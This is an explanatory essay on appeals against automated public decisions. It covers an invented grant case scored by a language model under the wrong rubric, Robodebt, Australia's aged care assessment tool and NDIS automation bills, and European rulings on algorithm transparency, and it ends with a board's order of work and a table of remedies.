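Research funders tend to limit appeals to errors of procedure because they don't want to repeat their reviewers' work for every disappointed applicant. Under the 2021 regulation for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, an applicant can ask for a review within 30 days if she thinks the funder applied the evaluation procedure incorrectly to her proposal. The review can't consider the proposal's merits. A committee of staff who took no part in the evaluation recommends either confirming the result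 or having the proposal evaluated again, mainly by new experts.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has accepted appeals on four grounds since 2011: a biased reviewer, a conflict of interest, a lack of expertise on the panel, and a factual error that could have substantially changed the outcome. It doesn't accept appeals that are based only on a difference of scientific opinion. If the institute's advisory council agrees with the applicant, a panel can review the same application again.

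According to its 2024 guide for applicants, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reconsiders whether a review was fair and reasonable in substance as well as procedure. But it holds no formal hearing, and it warns applicants that even a proven error may not lead to an award, because awards also depend on budgets and priorities.

The Horizon rule fits the grant applicant's suspicion best, since using version 6 of the rubric instead of version 7 would be an incorrect application of the procedure. Under the NIH list, she would struggle to find a ground for appeal, because the list covers faults in reviewers, not in files. A funder that scores applications with a language model should therefore add a rule allowing applicants to appeal on the ground that the model, the rubric or another part of the configuration differed from the declared one. It should let them raise this ground without evidence,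 because the evidence is in the funder's own records.

### Whether a fresh decision makes checking unnecessary

If a board can assess the applicant's proposal itself under version 7, it may not need to find out what the agency's software did in May to give her the grant she wants. This reasoning is mostly right for benefits with fixed rules. If a claimant should get 450 in housing support, for example, the board can calculate that amount and award it at the hearing.

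But most people never appeal. If 40 applicants failed because the agency used the wrong rubric, and 5 percent of them appealed, fresh decisions would help two people and leave 38 without a remedy. The agency might also use the same rubric next year, because nobody would have found the cause.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme, calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with irregular earnings appeared to owe money they didn't owe. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that then heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that this method could not prove a debt. These rulings were correct, but they were unpublished and didn't help people who hadn't appealed. The government didn't appeal against them and went on using the method for other people until November 2019.

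A board may also have to use the agency's software itself. If version 6 is still in the folder and the board runs the applicant's proposal through the same system without checking the configuration, the board will repeat the error and give it more authority.

Even with the right rubric, a new run for everyone who complains would be unfair to those who don't. Take a proposal that passes in 30 percent of runs. With a second run, its chance of passing at least once rises to 51 percent:

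1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

The board therefore needs a reason to grant a new run, and a departure from the declared procedure is a good one.

The argument is weakest for competitions. If everyone above the pass mark gets a grant, the board can decide one applicant's case without considering the others. If there is money for only the best 500 of 4,000 proposals, an applicant's result depends on the other 3,999. A new panel that reads only that applicant's proposal may be more generous than the original process was, and rereading all 4,000 would take months.

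### An aged care tool that assessors can't overrule

Australia subsidises help at home for older people through its Support at Home programme. An assessor visits or calls the person and enters answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue.

*Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports that early guidance promised assessors could override the tool's result, but the government removed that power before the tool became mandatory on 1 November 2025. The reasoning appears in *Dot points on override* (2026), internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under the freedom of information law. The law requires officials to classify people by criteria set out in rules, and the department concluded that these rules did not allow a level of ongoing home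 support that differed from the tool's. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend short-term care or a residential home, and the department planned to monitor how often they did.

The department argued that the algorithm gives people with similar needs similar funding and rests on more than 22,000 trial assessments. The consulting firm Taylor Fry, which had reviewed the trial data, said the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision was an important consideration in its opinion. Its task did not include assessing whether the system could work without that person. The trial therefore gives little support for removing the human override.

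A person who disagrees with her level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Liao reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. The department had finalised 606 of them by early June:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| Changed or set aside | 132 |
| Found to have no legal standing | 102 |
| Confirmed | 92 |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 |

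Reviewers changed 59 percent of the decisions that they either confirmed or changed. People mostly challenge results that surprise them, so this figure doesn't measure the error rate across all classifications. A changed decision also doesn't show that the software broke its rules, because the reviewer may have changed the level by correcting an answer. In that case, the algorithm had worked as declared on bad input.

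The 102 requests without standing never reached that stage. One possible reason is that only the older person or a registered supporter may ask for a review, so the department could turn away a daughter who hadn't registered. An agency should tell such a person how to fix the problem and extend the deadline while she does so.

Requests are also few compared with assessments. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If it kept up that pace, fewer than 1 percent of the people it assessed in the seven months to June asked for a review.

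The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the ombudsman's report of 26 October found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The public could not tell how answers produced results, and the department had not followed two recommendations from the official inquiry into Robodebt. The first called for plain explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The second called for a body to audit automated decisions. The investigation didn't test whether the tool's results were clinically right or how often they were wrong.

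The ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more about it. In October 2025, an official had written in the department's internal papers that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are fair. The rules set out only two of the algorithm's three layers. The third consists of equations that adjust for complicating factors. An expert who had these equations could calculate a person's level, but the person and her adviser could not.

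On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the classification algorithm. The ombudsman welcomed this but left open whether the published details would let independent specialists recalculate a person's level. If they do, the algorithm will be one of the easiest systems to check. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based, so a single mismatch between the original result and a re-run would show a fault, as with the housing support formula. The department updates the algorithm, so the checker would need the version in use on the day of the assessment.

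Checking the calculation would not reveal a poor assessment. Aged Care Insite points out that the tool contains 11 tests, each with its own error rate. If an assessor used all 11 and each had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong in 43 percent of assessments. In practice, assessors use only the tests they need, and a wrong answer doesn't always change the level. Still, a reviewer who can correct the answers but not the result cannot help someone whose needs the tool doesn't measure.

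In June the government created a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were. It later let assessors escalate complex cases. Liao says they can then change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding.

The opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment. The ombudsman similarly recommended letting officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department merely noted the recommendation. In late November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to allow an override, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The government expects to open a review route in January 2027 for exceptional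 circumstances and to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year.

Letting assessors override the algorithm would make bad results easier to correct but the procedure harder to check, because a level that differs from the algorithm's could then be a lawful judgement. Assessors should therefore record the original result and their reason for changing it.

### Disability budgets and the tribunal

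The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with lasting disabilities. Parliament passed a law to change it on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website, NDIS (2026). The bill that went to a Senate committee in May included new powers to let computer programs make decisions. Bills often change before they pass, so a claimant should check the final Act.

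Under that bill, the head of the scheme's agency could use a program even where the law requires discretion or an evaluative judgement. The bill listed decisions this applied to, and the minister could add others. The agency head would write a standard operating procedure for automating these judgements, and could replace a program's decision that was not "correct or preferable". The government's stated aim was a better, faster and more efficient service.

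Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, wrote that, to their knowledge, no Australian law had ever explicitly authorised the automation of discretionary decisions. They objected that only the agency head could replace a computer program's decision, and that the head could not delegate this power to staff. Requests would pile up in one office, and nothing in the bill required the agency head to consider them. They also feared that the arrangement would limit internal review, because existing law bars the agency head from reviewing his or her own decisions. However, the bill said that the replacement power would not limit other rights of review.

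If the standard operating procedure is precise and public, an appeal board could compare it with the record of a case. But Brennan and colleagues note that Parliament could not veto it. If the agency head can also change it at short notice, the board will need a dated copy of every version.

A separate reform, which the government planned to begin in mid-2026, changes how the agency calculates a person's budget. An assessor interviews the person using a questionnaire called I-CAN version 6, and a method set out in rules turns the assessment into a total. Brennan and colleagues write that, under the plan, staff could no longer adjust the budget and could only request another assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said that I-CAN was "not an automated system" because trained people conduct the interviews. Brennan and colleagues replied that a person's involvement makes a system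 less automated only if the person has real power over the outcome.

The two sides also disagree about what the Administrative Review Tribunal can do. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026), the tribunal keeps its role and has the same powers as the official who made the decision. It can examine whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the budget method correctly. It can also arrange for all or part of the assessment to be replaced, which may raise the budget, lower it or leave it unchanged. The critics expect the tribunal to lose its power to change a plan directly and be able only to order another assessment.

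Both accounts could be largely right, depending on what went wrong. Suppose the budget were set at A$1,500 for each point of assessed need. A person with 40 points should get A$60,000. If the agency gave her A$54,000 because the program used an old rate of A$1,350, the tribunal could apply the right rate and, according to the government, correct the budget itself. If the assessor gave her 40 points and she believes she needs 48, the tribunal would probably have to arrange a new assessment, and she might score 40 again on the same questionnaire. Under the present system, the tribunal can weigh her doctor's evidence and add a particular support to her plan.

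Under the reform, the tribunal may be well able to check whether the agency followed its procedure but less able to correct the result if the procedure is poor. The government justifies this by arguing that planners now have no standard way of collecting information, which leads to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. Fixed rules would reduce that problem but make the quality of the questionnaire much more important.

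On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a rival bill. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would apply across the federal government and generally ban automating discretionary judgements. Agencies would have to assess risks beforehand, explain decisions to the people affected and, for high-risk uses, ensure a person can override the system. The bill would also create a public register and let the ombudsman audit systems.

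The register and the audits would help a board find out what the declared procedure was. Bills from independent members rarely pass without the government's support, but future governments can use this one as a draft.

### What a reviewer must be able to inspect

European courts have dealt more directly with reviewers who can't see how a program works. In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, considered AERIUS, a program that authorities used in permit decisions to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or road adds to protected nature areas. The court warned that people can't effectively challenge the results of such a program if they don't know the choices, data and assumptions in it. It therefore required the government to publish all three in full, in time and without waiting for a request.

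The Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to computerised property valuations in 2018. Despite the openness about AERIUS, the Council of State struck down the permit scheme in 2019 because it relied on uncertain future improvements to nature.

Italy's Council of State went further in 2019, in cases about software that had assigned teachers to schools. Some teachers were sent far from home or given posts they hadn't wanted, while colleagues with lower rankings got better placements, and nobody could explain why. In April the court annulled the results for the teachers who had brought the case. It held that a judge must be able to review the whole automated process, including who designed the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant.

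In December the court added that the process must include a person who can check, confirm or reject the program's decision. It also refused to let software companies claim confidentiality, because a company that supplies tools for public decisions accepts the transparency those decisions require. Australia's aged care tool would probably fail the requirement for a person who can reject the result.

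These rulings give reviewers more access to information about a system than about what happened in one case, so the grant applicant's board also needs the record of the system's run on her application.

### An order of work for the board

The board in the invented case should start with the cheapest checks, because they will settle most appeals.

1. Demand the record. On the day the appeal arrives, the board orders the agency and its supplier to stop deleting anything about the case. It asks for the full case record, including any discarded runs. Fourteen days should be enough.
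2. Match the record to the manifest. The board compares the hashes with those the independent keeper registered before the call, and opens the commitment to the rubric. It checks the applicant's receipt against the file and adds up her marks under version 7. This takes perhaps an hour.
3. Verify or re-run. If doubt remains, the board checks the signed bundle from secure hardware, asks the supplier for a mathematical proof, or has an expert test the stored comments under both rubrics. Many repeated runs are the last resort.
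4. Decide what to infer from anything missing.
5. Choose a remedy.

The board should do the matching even if it can decide the case afresh, because a wrong hash would affect other people besides the applicant. It should also give her a short account of each check, including that her total is 61 under version 7 and that the officer had her proposal open for 25 minutes.

Courts start by presuming that officials acted properly, but a board that decides the case afresh has less reason to. Australian tribunals generally don't place a formal burden of proof on either side. If the agency had a duty to keep the record and didn't, the board should treat the procedure as not followed.

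Where the duty is unclear, the board can ask how many other records are missing and whose they are. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 applicants appealed, and three records are missing from the whole round. If records were lost at random, the chance that all three would belong to people who appealed is about 1 in 66,000. If the agency instead lost a whole day's records when a disk failed, the missing records are weak evidence about the rubric, but the applicant still can't get the check she was promised. A new assessment is fair in either case, and the suspicious pattern should also go to an auditor.

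### Choosing a remedy

The remedy should correct the fault that the board found:

| What the board finds | What it should order |
|---|---|
| The marks are right but the software used the old weights | Correct the total to 67 and have an officer read the proposal again |
| The model received version 6 | A new assessment under version 7 |
| An official ran the proposal several times and kept the lowest score | Restore the result of the first valid run |
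| The officer didn't read the proposal | A proper reading by someone else |
| The agency lost the record | A new assessment under version 7 |
| Everything matches | Dismiss the procedural complaint |

With the old weights, the board has only the officer's part left to judge. He read the proposal believing that it had failed, so he should see the correct score before anyone makes a final decision. A board that cannot replace decisions can send the case back with the correct score, which leaves the agency little room for another mistake.

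A new assessment is harder if the supplier has retired the model. A replacement model or a human panel could give a quite different score. Instead, the agency could mix the applicant's proposal with 20 others from the same round, ten that narrowly passed and ten that narrowly failed, and ask a panel to rank them without knowing which is which. If hers ranks among those that passed, she should get the grant. The panel would need several reviewers because reviewers often disagree, but this is still fairer than giving her an absolute score by a method that was used for nobody else.

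A refused grant applicant has nothing to lose from a new assessment, but a person with a disability budget could have it reduced. She may put up with an error rather than complain and take that risk. When the agency has broken its own procedure, the board should let her keep at least the budget she already had, if the law allows it.

### Other cases with the same fault

A board usually has power only over the case in front of it. But if the applicant's record contains the hash of version 6, the agency can search all 4,000 records for that hash in minutes. The board should ask the agency to run this search, publish the finding without personal details, and send a copy to the auditor or ombudsman. Publication matters because other people with Robodebt debts could not rely on Carney's rulings, which were unpublished.

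The agency should then contact everyone affected without waiting for them to appeal. The 30-day appeal deadline will often have passed, so the agency should waive it for this fault. If it finds, for example, that version 6 wrongly excluded 12 people and wrongly let in nine others, it should give the 12 new decisions. The nine should normally keep their grants, because they did nothing wrong and have probably hired staff and begun their research.

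Delay makes remedies harder to carry out. Robodebt ended in 2019, but OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that Parliament was still passing a law to ease payments from a class action settlement in September 2026. Rerunning a whole round is realistic only at the start, as in the American visa lottery, where the State Department voided the results before it had issued any visas.

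### When the money is gone

By the time the board decides, the agency may have promised its whole budget to other applicants. The simplest way to prepare for this is to hold some money back. If the agency awards 500 grants of $200,000 each, 1 percent of the budget would pay for five successful appeals. Anything left over can go to the best unfunded proposals once the appeals are finished.

The agency could also pay a successful appellant from the next round's budget. That leaves one fewer grant for next year's applicants, who had no part in the mistake, but the loss is shared among many people and doesn't break a promise to anyone. A multi-year grant can often start a few months late without much harm, although a researcher whose job ended in the meantime may need a bridging payment.

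American contract disputes follow stricter rules. When a company complains to the Government Accountability Office in time, the agency normally can't proceed with the contract unless it has urgent reasons. The office decides within 100 days. Freezing 500 grants because of one complaint would be excessive, and under Horizon Europe's rules a review must not delay the selection of other proposals. But an agency could wait until the 30-day appeal period ends before it signs the lowest-ranked grants, which a successful appeal would be most likely to displace.

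If none of this is possible, the board should still correct the applicant's record. A researcher with few earlier grants may have to disclose past refusals, and a statement that her proposal passed under the declared rubric could help her with the next funder. A corrected record is a poor substitute for a grant, so the agency should also refund her appeal costs and let her resubmit the proposal without a waiting period.
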